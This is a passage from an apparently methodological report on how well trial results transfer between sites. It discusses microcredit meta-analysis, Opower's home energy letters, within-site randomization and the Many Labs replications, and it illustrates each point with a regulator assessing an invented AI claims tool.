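In *Context Matters for Size* (2013), Pritchett and Sandefur warned against "simple analogies to clinical medicine". In *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (2015), they argued that a policymaker would often do better with a non-experimental estimate from the right country, despite its bias, than with a randomized trial from another one. A regulator faces the same choice when an organization has its own before-and-after records on an AI tool and the only randomized trials took place elsewhere. The right choice depends on how much the true effects differ between places. Pritchett and Sandefur judged this from the differences between the separate estimates, which are partly due to chance.

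### A model with three levels

Meager used a Bayesian hierarchical model, a kind that the statistician Donald Rubin applied to parallel experiments in 1981. Its first two levels are the random-effects model from the background section, and the third states what the analyst believed before seeing the data. In this report's notation (Meager's paper uses τ for the average effect):

1. Data within a site: yᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, sᵢ²). The estimate from site i scatters around that site's true effect θᵢ because of chance.
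2. Effects across sites: θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²). The true effects scatter around the average μ.
3. Priors: μ ~ Normal(0, 1000²) and τ ~ half-Cauchy(0, 10). These are probability distributions for the average and the spread.

The prior on μ allows average effects of hundreds of dollars in either direction, so it hardly influences the answer. The half-Cauchy prior puts half its probability on a τ below $10, but its long tail allows much larger values.

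Meager's main version replaces the first level with the individual households' data. For each country, it estimates the average outcome without the loans and the effect of the loans, and it allows the two to be correlated. Countries with more profitable businesses might gain more because the owners are more talented, or less because the owners have already made the best investments.

A computer then draws many thousands of combinations of μ, τ and the site effects, favoring those that fit both the data and the priors. The spread of the draws measures the joint uncertainty about these quantities, so the intervals account for uncertainty about τ.

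### Moving each site's result toward the average

The same model gives an estimate for each site by partial pooling. If the average and τ are known, the weight on a site's own result is

weight = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

and the rest goes to the average. In the insurance example, τ² was 15.2 and each squared standard error was 4. The organization where errors rose by 4 points therefore keeps a weight of 15.2/(15.2 + 4) = 0.79 on its own result. Its estimate becomes 0.79 × (−4) + 0.21 × 3, or about −2.5. The best performer moves down from 8 to about 7.

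The estimates move toward the average because extreme results are more likely than middling ones to be partly due to luck. The manager of the organization with a result of −4 should still suspect the tool. That result alone has a 95% interval from −7.9 to −0.1. After partial pooling, the interval is −6.0 to 0.9, and the probability that the tool increases errors there is about 92%. If the organization had tested fewer files and had a standard error of 4, its estimate would have moved almost to zero.

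These figures hold only if τ is exactly 3.9. The estimate for the same organization would be −0.3 if τ were 1.9, the low end of its confidence interval, and −3.8 if τ were 10.6, the high end. A manager deciding whether to switch the tool off therefore needs to know how much the other organizations differ from one another.

### What the seven trials showed together

Meager estimated that access to microcredit raised household profit by $6.80 every two weeks, with a 95% interval from −$3.00 to $24.50. Households without access earned about $95. There was about a 15% chance that the average effect was negative and about a 15% chance that it exceeded $13. Loans therefore probably helped a little on average, but the transformation Yunus hoped for is very unlikely.

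For some outcomes, estimates from an ordinary pooled regression, which assumes one effect everywhere, showed less uncertainty. The regression estimated a revenue gain of $22.50, with an interval from $4.60 to $40.40. The hierarchical model estimated $14.50, with an interval from −$1.40 to $43.50. Its estimate was lower because the most precise trials had results near zero and pulled the others toward them, and its interval was wider because it allowed for differences between countries.

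For the next comparable country, Meager forecast a 25% chance of a negative effect on profit, a 50% chance of an effect between zero and $11, and a 25% chance of a larger effect. The 95% prediction interval was almost three times as wide as the pooled regression's interval.

The best-known finding is that about 60% of the variation in the seven results was chance. This number averages three measures over six outcomes. Only one of the three is directly a share of variance:

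share due to chance = sᵢ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

It was 50% for profit, business spending, revenue and consumption, 30% for durable goods and 20% for temptation goods, an average of slightly over 40%. The other two measures, which compare the model's estimates for each site with the overall average in different ways, were about 57% and 80%. So whether most of the variation appears to be chance depends on the measure used.

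Like I², the share depends on the size of the trials. With four times as many households in each trial, chance would have accounted for about 20% of the variation in profit instead of 50%. Meager was right that comparing the raw estimates exaggerates the real differences. But the forecast in dollars is more useful than the percentage to somebody deciding whether to subsidize loans in an eighth country.

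The similarity of the effects is also more impressive because the seven populations differed. Meager calculated the same measures for average outcomes in the comparison groups and found that almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance.

### What seven sites can reveal about τ

With seven sites, the estimate of τ depends partly on the model. As a check, Meager fitted a version that ignored any link between a country's starting level and its effect. The average effect on profit barely changed, but the interval for consumption widened from [−$6.30, $13.20] to [−$11.30, $22.20]. The average of the three measures would have been about 54% instead of 60%.

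The prior matters for the same reason. In the insurance example, a flat prior, which treats all values of τ as equally likely beforehand, gives a median estimate for τ of 4.8 points. An analyst who expected the organizations to be nearly alike might use a half-Cauchy prior with half its probability below 1 point, which would give 3.3. With either prior, the analyst would conclude that the organizations differ considerably, because the six results rule out a τ near zero. But the estimated true effect for the organization with a result of −4 would be roughly −3 with the flat prior and −2 with the half-Cauchy prior. With sixty organizations, the two priors would give nearly the same answer. A regulator with only six should try several priors, and if the decision changes with the prior, there is not enough data to settle it.

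Meager argues that priors are worth using when there are only seven data points, because they make the estimates much steadier while adding a little bias. The model also assumes that nobody could have ranked the sites' effects in advance.

### Prior business experience and the terms of the loan

Meager then tried to explain the real differences that remained. Among households that had no business before the lenders arrived, the effect on profit was almost exactly zero in every country where Meager could estimate it. Households that already had a business gained much more on average, but the effect varied widely between countries. In an earlier version of the paper, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, Meager reported that these households made up 27% of the total and accounted for nearly all the variation between studies.

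The team in India had found a large, statistically significant benefit for existing business owners, but the extra benefit was negligible in some countries and apparently negative in others when all the trials were analyzed together. The Indian result alone would therefore have been a poor basis for advising lenders everywhere to concentrate on these owners. Prior business experience identifies the households whose results are hard to predict, but it doesn't explain why owners in one country gained and those in another did not. Pritchett and Sandefur had argued in *Context Matters for Size* that in important cases the causes lie in a country's economy and institutions, which a trial in one place cannot vary.

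Features of the loans and the studies are harder to assess because there were "more possible explanations than data points" (Microeconomic Insights). Meager used ridge regression, which keeps each coefficient close to zero unless the evidence for it is strong, and interpreted only the ranking of the coefficients. Interest rates, loan size and whether the lender targeted women predicted the effects better than whether researchers had randomized individuals or communities. Cheaper loans, smaller loans and loans open to both sexes were associated with better results.

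The studies' methods ranked low, which is somewhat reassuring, because differences caused by methods would not be real differences in effect. The ranking of the loan terms is weaker evidence. Ethiopia's loans averaged 118% of national income and no other country's exceeded 36%, so the result for loan size largely compares Ethiopia with the other countries. The result for interest rates depends in the same way on Mexico and the Philippines.

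### Vivalt's wider collection of trials

Seven trials of one policy might be unusually consistent. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, assembled 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development program, 474 of them randomized, and found much more real variation. Chance accounted for only 9% of the variation in results. For the median combination of program and outcome, someone using existing studies to predict whether a similar study would find benefit or harm would be right 67% of the time. The typical error in predicting the effect's size was 2.15 times the average effect. Collins, in *Generalisability*, quotes less favorable figures from the 2020 version, with predictions of benefit or harm right 61% of the time and a typical error of about 2.49 times the average effect.

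If effects follow a normal distribution, a forecast that is right 67% of the time implies a τ slightly more than twice the average effect. In the insurance example, τ is 1.3 times the average, so a forecast of benefit would be right at 78% of new sites. Vivalt's breakdown shows how the average and the spread combine.

| Average effect | Low τ² | Medium τ² | High τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69% | 54% | 53% |
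| Medium | 77% | 62% | 53% |
| Large | 98% | 81% | 66% |

The 98% comes from a single combination. Programs with large average effects usually had large spreads too, so they were not reliably safer choices.

Predictions were right at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations, including bed nets against malaria and cash payments to families for enrolling their children in school. The cash payments had an I² of 96%, but their effects ranged from small to large benefits, so their direction was still predictable. For most outcomes of microfinance, which includes microcredit, predictions were right only slightly more than half the time. This could be true even if countries differ little, because the direction of an effect is hard to predict when the average is near zero. It therefore does not necessarily contradict Meager, whose forecast gave a 75% chance of higher profit. Meager also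 suggests that Vivalt may have found more variation because Vivalt included non-randomized studies.

Knowing more about the programs helped only modestly. For each combination, Vivalt chose the one study characteristic that fitted best. That characteristic reduced τ² from 0.0010 to 0.0008 for cash payments and school enrollment, and by two-thirds for deworming and children's weight. But the deworming result comes from only nine studies, and the best of many characteristics will often fit so few studies well by luck. A pattern across the whole collection, reported in the published article (Vivalt 2020), seems more dependable. Programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for study size. For similar reasons, a trial of an AI tool may overstate its ordinary effect if the developer's staff train every user.

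One trial is a poor substitute for several when a regulator wants to estimate how much other sites will differ. Vivalt found a correlation of 0.54 between τ² and the average standard deviation of the individual effects for the same program and outcome, but the relationship was much noisier for single studies.

Pritchett has not changed position since Meager's study. Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, calculated that predictions about private schooling based only on rigorous studies had three times the error of predictions based on each country's own biased estimate. Partial pooling could in principle use both kinds of evidence, but the analyst would have to specify how large the bias might be, which usually only randomized trials can measure well.

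### Randomizing inside some of the sites

Meager and Vivalt could estimate τ because every study compared people who had access to a program with people who did not. A trial that randomizes whole organizations lacks that comparison within any site. *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization* (Hoshino, 2026) proves that such a trial cannot reveal τ without further assumptions, however many organizations take part.

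An invented case, built like one of Hoshino's, shows why. Without an AI tool, half of all organizations make errors in 10% of files and the other half in 30%. In one world, the tool changes nothing. In another, it cuts errors from 30% to 10% at the weaker organizations and raises them from 10% to 30% at the stronger ones. In both worlds, half the organizations have an error rate of 10% and half have 30%, both among those using the tool and among those not using it. The trial therefore produces the same data in either world, with an average effect of zero, even though τ is zero in the first and 20 percentage points in the second.

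In symbols,

τ² = v₁ + v₀ − 2c

where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the organizations' error rates with and without the tool, and c is the covariance between the two rates at the same organization. Assigning whole organizations provides v₁ and v₀ but never c. Here both variances are 100, and c is 100 in the first world and −100 in the second. The trial can still show whether, say, large organizations benefit more than small ones on average. It cannot show how much organizations of the same size differ.

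Hoshino proposes choosing some sites at random and randomizing people within them, while each remaining site stays entirely in one condition. The missing covariance is estimated from the chosen sites. Chance inflates the squared difference between the two groups at a site, so Hoshino corrects it by multiplying results from different participants, whose chance errors are independent. The estimate approaches the true value as the number of these sites grows, even if every site remains small.

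The method requires the intervention to be the same under both kinds of assignment. A pill easily meets that condition, but an AI tool may not if caseworkers learn from its flags. Hoshino notes that such spillovers need to be modeled separately. A regulator could at least use within-site randomization for tools that staff can't easily learn from.

Hoshino tested the approach on the International Stroke Trial, which had randomized 19,435 patients within hospitals to receive or avoid aspirin. After using 75 hospitals as a pilot, Hoshino kept both groups' results at about 45 of the other 151 and deleted one group's results at the rest, as if those hospitals had used only one treatment. Hoshino then used the remaining data to estimate the error of a fixed forecast of each hospital's benefit. Keeping both groups more often at small and medium-sized hospitals reduced the variance around the complete-data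 estimate by 34%, compared with choosing the same number of hospitals with equal probability.

Even with the complete data, we can't tell much about how widely aspirin's effect varied between hospitals. Across 226 hospitals with 16,047 patients, the estimated τ for deaths within 14 days was about 5 percentage points, with an interval from zero to nearly 10. For death or dependency at six months, the estimate of τ² was negative, which can happen after the correction for chance. The interval for τ still extended above 9 points, while the average benefit on that outcome was only 1.7 points. Even with hundreds of hospitals, an average of 71 patients per hospital was too few to separate real differences from chance with any precision.

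The Honduras data came from a program that gave poor households productive assets, training and coaching. Researchers had randomized households within 40 villages, and Hoshino analyzed the consumption of 1,529 of them. Before the correction, the standard deviation of the program's effect between villages was estimated at about 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, or very roughly 22% of consumption. Afterward it was 0.09, so chance had produced about 84% of the apparent variance. Village population and distance could explain 14% of the variance between villages before the correction and 62% after it. The amount they explained fell, but the unexplained part fell much further. Adding one more term to the model lowered the 62% to 50%. The approximate 95% bounds for the corrected standard deviation run from almost zero to 0.24, so the program's effect may have been about the same in every village or may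 have varied as much as the uncorrected estimate suggested.

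## Home energy reports: when early sites mislead about later ones

The microcredit trials were too few, and Hoshino's hospitals and villages too small, to show precisely how much effects differ between sites. Trials of Opower's home energy reports were both numerous and large. Opower, a company that works for electricity utilities, mails their customers a two-page letter with energy-saving tips and a bar chart comparing each household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size. Nearly every utility ran the program as a randomized trial, because leaving some addresses off a mailing list is easy. By February 2013 there had been 111 trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States.

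*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott 2015) tested how well the first ten of these trials would have predicted the results of the other 101. A site is the group of customers in one trial, and some utilities ran several trials.

### Ten good trials and a forecast that failed

The letters appeared to reduce electricity use at every site, by between 0.50% and 2.63%, with an average of 1.31%. Chance explains little of that range (I² was 87%), and the published figures imply a between-site standard deviation τ of about 0.4 percentage points. The size of the saving mattered because utilities could instead fund other conservation programs, which cost roughly 2 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour saved. Over two years, the letters cost less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour saved at the best site and 14 times as much at the worst.

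The first ten sites had 508,295 households and saved 1.67% on average, with a standard error of 0.06. From this, Allcott's working paper of the same name (2012, revised 2014) predicted that a national program would save about 1.7%, or $2.3 billion, in its first year. But the next 101 sites saved 1.26% on average.

Allcott also used data on the early households, such as their heating, house size and income, to try to correct for differences between early and later sites. One method reweighted the early households so that their average characteristics matched those of the later sites. It predicted savings of 1.66%, close to the uncorrected average. The other method assumed that savings rose or fell in a straight line with each characteristic, and predicted 1.92%. Homes with electric heating had saved about one point more than others, and they made up 28% of homes at the later sites compared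 with 12% at the early ones, so this correction raised the forecast. The two forecasts were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 points, errors worth $560 million to $920 million a year nationally. Predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated across sites.

### What a forecast for new sites has to assume

Allcott lists four assumptions that together justify applying a trial's results to a target population. The first two make the trial itself trustworthy, and the other two are "external" versions of the first two.

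| Assumption | Meaning | In Opower's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among similar households, getting the letters is unrelated to how much electricity they would use with or without them | Random assignment guarantees it |
| Overlap | Every type of household could end up in either group | Random assignment guarantees it |
| External unconfoundedness | Similar households respond equally, on average, at trial sites and target sites | It failed |
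| External overlap | Every type of household at the target sites also appears at the trial sites | Household characteristics overlapped well, but those of utilities did not |

If all four hold, the analyst can reweight the results:

effect at target = Σₓ (effect on type x in the trials) × (share of type x at target)

Suppose the invented claims tool cuts errors by 6 points in electronic files but raises them by 1 point in scanned ones. Where 80% of files are electronic, errors would fall by 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.6 points. Where only 30% are electronic, they would fall by 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 points. An analyst can get the second figure from the first group's trial data by giving each electronic file a weight of 0.3/0.8 and each scanned file a weight of 0.7/0.2. Because the few scanned files then count so heavily, 1,000 files provide about as much information as 390 equally weighted ones.

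External unconfoundedness is a strong assumption when there is only one trial site, because it requires similar people at that site and at the target to respond identically. With many sites, it requires only that the differences in response average out. They will if the sites were chosen at random, but there is no reason to expect this if the sites decided for themselves whether to take part.

### Why more sites did not remove the error

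Let b be the gap between the average effect at sites that sign up early and the average at the target sites. With k early sites of similar size, the expected squared error of the forecast is

b² + (τ² + s²) / k

where s is the standard error at one site. More sites shrink the second term and leave b² unchanged. Random selection makes b zero, so the average of ten random Opower sites would typically miss the overall average by about 0.13 points. The first ten missed it by about 0.4, roughly the typical error of a single site picked at random.

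The random-effects methods from the background section would still have produced a forecast that was too high. Applied to the ten early results, they put the average saving between about 1.45% and 2.03%, which excludes the later average of 1.26%. The prediction interval for one new site, roughly 0.9% to 2.6%, covers most later sites. But about one in six later sites probably had a true effect below the interval, compared with an expected one in forty.

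Allcott also checked how the error changed as sites joined in their actual order. The average across the sites so far became about as accurate as one from randomly chosen sites only when 10 to 30 of the 111 sites remained. Correcting for the utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. With more sites it helped, but random selection was still more accurate.

### Who signed up first

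Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to get the first ten, starting with people they knew. These early sites were unusually favorable, although neither the founders nor the utilities had much idea where the letters would work best. An even earlier academic experiment, in which researchers hung similar comparisons on about 300 doors in a wealthy California suburb, found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites.

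Part of the reason was that people in richer and more environmentalist areas responded more to the letters, and utilities there were more likely to buy them, sometimes because state rules required conservation programs. Within a utility, managers often began with the heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and moved on to others later. On average, each new trial at the same utility saved 0.09 points less than the previous one. About a third of that decline disappeared once Allcott allowed for how much electricity the households used.

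Ownership also made the first ten sites look better than the later ones. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers saved about half a percentage point less than customers of cooperatives, perhaps because they trusted the company less. By 2013, however, investor-owned utilities made up 74% of Opower's partners but only 19% of large US utilities, so ownership biased the full set of 111 trials toward lower savings than in the country as a whole. A regulator can tell which way a set of sites is biased only after specifying the population the forecast is for.

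Together, the measured characteristics of utilities explained just under a third of the decline in the reports' effect from earlier to later sites. Some of the rest may have occurred because people everywhere had become less responsive by 2012. Allcott found no link between the decline and changes in local wages or electricity use, but could not rule out a general fall in responsiveness. If there was one, even a random sample of sites in 2009 would have given too high a forecast for 2012.

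The average of all 111 trials implies national savings of $1.80 billion in the first year. Adjusting for the characteristics of utilities that had not joined lowers this to $1.45 billion, well below the $2.3 billion forecast from the first ten sites. Even the adjusted estimate depends on the assumption that utilities that had joined do not differ from the rest in unmeasured ways that affect savings.

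### Hospitals that host trials

Medical trials have a similar problem. Allcott compared US hospitals that had hosted a registered trial with those that had not. Of 4,653 hospitals, 1,722 had hosted a trial of a drug or similar treatment, and 1,265 had hosted one of surgery or radiation. The hospitals that had hosted surgery or radiation trials had on average 256 more beds than other hospitals and were much more likely to be in cities. They also offered about six more of 21 advanced technologies, followed accepted surgical practice more closely, and had lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. But their patients rated communication worse and acquired more conditions in hospital, possibly because they were already sicker.

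One case suggests that treatments sometimes work better at trial hospitals, although these comparisons do not show that they do. In the 1990s, two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials found it fairly effective. Researchers later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs.

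Microcredit lenders that work with researchers are also unusual. Of 1,903 lenders in a global database, only 35 had been partners in a randomized trial of any kind. Those 35 averaged 850,000 borrowers, compared with 50,000 for the rest. Meager's forecast for the next country is therefore more reliable for a large lender than for a small one.

### Local records or trials from elsewhere

Early trials can mislead badly, but an organization that relies only on its own data, without a randomized trial, may do worse. Allcott tested this on the first ten sites by comparing electricity use before and after the letters, adjusting for weather. These local estimates missed the randomized result at the same site by 1.8 points on average, which is more than the whole effect. Adding a comparison with other utilities in the same state did not help. Using the average from the other nine trials missed by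 only 0.33 points.

Pritchett and Sandefur's case for local estimates looks stronger in other fields. *"Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence" is Bad Advice* (Pritchett, 2023) extends it with an example about trousers. If men exaggerate their height by an inch or two but differ by much more, trousers based on each man's reported height will fit better than trousers made for the average man. Workers who moved to the United States from 42 countries earned on average 4.9 times what they would have at home, with a standard deviation of 3.3 between countries. Comparing migrants with similar people who stayed behind overstated that gain by only about 0.8, so each country's own biased estimate was a better guide than the average. For microcredit, local estimates always did better on profit but only sometimes on consumption.

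Pritchett had no trials to draw on for the 42 countries, so the "true" gains come from a statistical correction of the same survey data. Pritchett argues that this correction probably overstates the bias, which would make the local estimates look less accurate than they are. But the comparison would miss an error that affects both the original and the corrected figures. Allcott's comparison is more reliable because its true effects came from randomized trials.

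The two results are still compatible. Local estimates are more accurate than results from other sites when their bias is smaller than the real differences between sites, as with migrants' wages. The letters changed electricity use by less than 2%, while many other factors change it by more. Pritchett also suggests, as a compromise, correcting each local estimate by the average bias found elsewhere. For Opower, this would reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error of the local estimates from 2.1 points to about 1.7. The average of the other trials had a typical error of 0.4 points, or about 0.6 after adding the site-selection bias that affected the later sites.

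So an organization considering the claims tool shouldn't assume that either source is better. If the organization resembles the six in the trials, the trial average would typically miss the tool's true effect there by about 4.3 points. To see how far off its own before-and-after comparison might be, the organization can make the same comparison for years when nothing important changed. If the error rate often moved by 5 points in those years, the trials elsewhere are probably the better guide.

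### Choosing the sites

Choosing sites at random removes site-selection bias even when nobody knows why effects differ. Stratified sampling, which chooses at random within groups of similar sites, also improves precision. In Allcott's example, grouping sites by how rich and environmentalist their areas were reduced the error by about 6.5% with fewer than 14 sites.

The practical difficulty is getting the chosen sites to take part. Planners of a US job-training evaluation in the 1980s hoped to select sites at random within 20 groups, but only 16 of the 200 sites they approached agreed. Allcott suggests putting extra effort into recruiting reluctant sites. An organization that runs all the sites can decide which ones take part, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did when it randomly allocated AI devices for colonoscopy.

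When there is money for only a few sites, choosing them deliberately may be better than choosing them at random. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) looked for the best places to test a program that helps migrant workers send money home by phone. They started from one trial in Bangladesh and simulated further trials on hundreds of migration routes in South Asia. The most useful sites were fairly typical ones where the benefit was uncertain. Testing where they expected the largest effect, and then assuming the same effect everywhere, did more harm than running no new trial. A single randomly chosen site was almost useless, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because random selection was paired with a single decision for all routes, while the optimal strategy allowed a separate decision for each route.

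Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, instead prepare for the worst case. Let Cᵢⱼ be the largest difference in effect that could exist between test site i and target site j. The planner picks the k test sites that minimize

Σⱼ (smallest Cᵢⱼ among the chosen sites i)

This is the same calculation as placing k warehouses as close as possible to their customers. The estimate for each target site then uses only the most similar test site, whereas partial pooling uses all of them. Using only the most similar site is provably the best approach in the worst case if effects may differ a lot between sites, because adding less similar sites increases bias more than it reduces chance error.

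But the planner has to know the values of C. In Opower's trials, sites with similar households did not reliably have similar effects, so values based on household characteristics could have led to bad choices. *From Local to Global* (2019) also works out where to place a new experiment and when to run one locally, and it found detailed data on people's prior characteristics crucial to both decisions. A regulator who can study twenty or more sites should probably choose them at random within groups, and select sites deliberately only when the budget covers fewer.

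### When reweighting is justified

Often the trials are already finished, so an analyst can only reweight them. Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues (2019), in *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis*, point out that ordinary pooling gives more weight to precise trials whether or not their participants resemble the people the conclusion is about. In their example, 11 trials tested a group of blood-pressure drugs in patients with kidney disease. Only 6% of participants were African American, and seven trials had none, so the pooled result is weak evidence about African American patients. To reweight the trials, an analyst needs their individual records and a random sample of the target population, with the same characteristics measured in both. Nobody in that sample has to receive the treatment, so a regulator could collect such data from organizations that have never used an AI tool.

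The method assumes external unconfoundedness for every trial, meaning that similar people respond alike everywhere. Analysts can test this by checking whether each type of person shows the same effect in every trial. Opower's first ten sites would probably have failed the test. When Allcott predicted each site's effect from the other nine, correcting for household characteristics increased the average error from 0.33 to 0.46 points. But Dahabreh and colleagues stress that passing the test would not prove the assumption. Comparing early sites with one another cannot reveal the influence of anything they all share, such as a manager who was keen to sign up.

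Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show that the right formula depends on why two populations differ. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older. Write do(x) for giving people treatment x in an experiment, z for age and P* for probabilities in New York. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then

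P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

which is the earlier reweighting formula in terms of probabilities.

Suppose instead that nobody recorded age, and z is language skill, which tends to rise with age but doesn't affect the outcome. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are more skilled because they are older, the result does need adjusting. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim ask analysts to draw a diagram of causes and mark each place where the two populations might differ. The diagram determines whether a result can be transferred and which formula to use.

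The formula also changes if the treatment affects z. In one such case, the analyst has to replace P*(z) with P*(z | x), the distribution of z among people in New York who already get treatment x. With the claims tool, z could be how often caseworkers check a file twice. The tool may change that habit, so a regulator could not reweight by how often caseworkers did it before the tool arrived, as they could with age.

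### A vendor's first customers

A company selling an AI tool will probably find its first customers much as Opower did, through personal contacts and managers who already like the idea. Those organizations may have cleaner records and more willing staff, and they may start with the department that makes the most mistakes. Early results would then overstate how well the tool would work at later sites. The bias could also go the other way if organizations that are quick to try new tools have already fixed most of their errors by other means. Allcott could not have predicted even the direction of Opower's bias from the household data.

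A regulator could ask the vendor for the start dates of all its customers, including those who stopped using the tool, and plot each site's effect against its start date. For Opower, savings fell by 0.17 points for each year later that a site started. A World Bank blog post on the study recommends routinely comparing trial sites with the population the program is meant for, which the regulator could do before any later results arrive.

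Such a plot is harder to interpret for AI because the tool, unlike Opower's letters, may change a good deal between early and later customers. If the tool improves while later customers benefit less from any given version, the two trends could cancel out. The plot would then be flat, and the early results would seem to apply to everyone. To separate the trends, the regulator would need early and late customers to test the same version at the same time. Local validation by each new customer would not be enough, because it does not measure how the tool would perform at organizations that have not bought it yet.

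## Many Labs: pre-registered experiments in dozens of laboratories

Psychologists planned each Many Labs project as a single study, unlike Opower's trials, which accumulated as utilities joined one at a time. Dozens of laboratories ran the same short experiments, and the organizers fixed the analysis before collecting any data. They wanted to know why published findings so often fail to replicate. The original result may have been a fluke, in which case the effect should be absent at every site. Or the effect may be real but depend on who takes part and where, in which case it should appear at some sites and not at others, and τ would be large.

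### Thirteen effects in 36 samples

Richard Klein and colleagues reported the first project in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). They found collaborators through an online forum, a mailing list and personal contacts, and collected 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Of these samples, 25 were American and nine took part online. To join, a team had to follow the protocol as written, document any departures from it, test at least 80 people and post a video of its procedure so that outsiders could check its compliance.

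Participants completed experiments on 13 effects on one website, which stored all the data centrally. In the anchoring questions, people saw a number that was far too high or too low and then estimated a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest. In the currency experiment, some people filled in their personal details over a faint picture of banknotes. The original researchers had found that this made people more favorable to the existing social system, an example of what psychologists call priming.

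The wording varied between sites. One exercise asked people to imagine meeting a Muslim stranger, and the Turkish team changed the stranger to a Christian because the original wording would have tested a different idea in Turkey. A regulator has the same problem when two organizations need different settings to get the same service from an AI tool.

Ten of the 13 effects replicated. Imagining contact with a stranger from another group had a barely detectable effect on willingness to meet such people, and only 4 of 36 samples showed a significant result in the expected direction. Two priming effects, from banknotes and from the American flag, did not replicate at all.

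Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often blame an unnoticed difference in context. Yarkoni (2013), in *What we can and can't learn from the Many Labs Replication Project*, doubted that this could explain the currency result, because the original effect was nearly a full standard deviation. The average across the 36 samples was about zero, and the upper limit of the confidence interval for τ was 0.11 standard deviations. Even if τ were that high, the original effect would be about eight times τ from the average, so a fluke or a flaw in the original study is a much more likely explanation.

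### A second project with more varied sites

The first project might have picked unusually stable effects, so *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 effects, including some expected to vary, on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. About half of the 125 samples received each protocol. Reviewers examined the protocols before data collection, so they could correct weak designs without being influenced by the results.

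Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance. The median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the new ones. Eleven effects, most of them among the largest, varied significantly between sites according to Cochran's Q. The order of the tasks and whether people took part online or in a laboratory made very little difference.

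Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, reanalyzed both projects and 11 similar ones. These are some of their estimates for Many Labs 1, in standard deviations of individual answers:

| Effect | Average | τ (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, height of Everest | 2.41 | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.96) | 91% |
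| "Allow" or "forbid" in a question about free speech | 1.93 | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.69) | 76% |
| Describing a choice as gains or losses | 0.66 | 0.00 (0 to 0.21) | 0% |
| Attributing a quotation to a liked or disliked person | 0.31 | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.28) | 52% |
| Sunk costs | 0.29 | 0.05 (0 to 0.15) | 9% |
| Imagined contact | 0.12 | 0.08 (0 to 0.20) | 21% |
| Flag priming | 0.02 | 0.00 (0 to 0.12) | 0% |
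| Currency priming | −0.02 | 0.00 (0 to 0.11) | 0% |

Everest has by far the largest τ, but its average effect is 3.5 times its τ, so the effect should be reversed at practically no site. If true effects follow a normal distribution, the quotation effect would be reversed at about 3% of sites and the imagined contact effect at about 7%. In Many Labs 2, the effect with the largest τ concerned whether people place richer residents farther north on a map. Its average correlation was 0.20 and its τ was 0.25, so it would be reversed at about one site in five. An AI tool whose effect varied this much relative to its average would need local testing almost everywhere.

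### Why weak effects varied little

Across 43 effects measured as differences between groups, Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the size of the average effect and τ. The 22 effects whose average was not significantly different from zero had an average τ of only 0.018. Yarkoni had already noticed in the first Many Labs project that larger effects varied more between laboratories, which surprised him because psychologists tended to think small effects were the fragile ones.

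One reason is simple. If a picture of banknotes does nothing to anybody, no difference between laboratories can make it do more or less. Another possible reason is measurement error, which shrinks a correlation by a factor that depends on how reliable the two measures are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If this factor is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 at three sites, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A true correlation of 0.3 gives a standard deviation of 0.03, and a true correlation of zero gives a standard deviation of zero. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues had no reliability data to test this explanation. It probably accounts for only part of the pattern, because all the laboratories used the same materials. Local knowledge may also matter. People who live near Chicago are more likely to know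 its population, so a misleading number should influence them less.

Vivalt found a similar link between the average effect and the spread of effects in development programs. But an AI tool with no average effect may still have effects in some organizations. Unlike the banknotes, which had no obvious way to help at one university and harm at another, a tool that flags mistakes can catch errors in one office and distract careful staff in the next.

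Even these projects could have missed small differences between sites. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues estimated the average chance of detecting an I² of 25% at 43%. In Many Labs 1, that I² corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, more than half the size of the average effect of imagined contact.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, quotes Judd and Kenny's contrary view that effects vary more than chance predicts "even in exact replication studies". Olsson-Collentine and colleagues discuss McShane and colleagues' broader conclusion that if results vary at all when everybody uses the same web page, they must vary far more in ordinary research. This conclusion is more useful to a regulator, because most of the samples were students doing a short task on a screen, and organizations that use an AI tool differ in many more ways than those samples did.

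### What pre-registration controls

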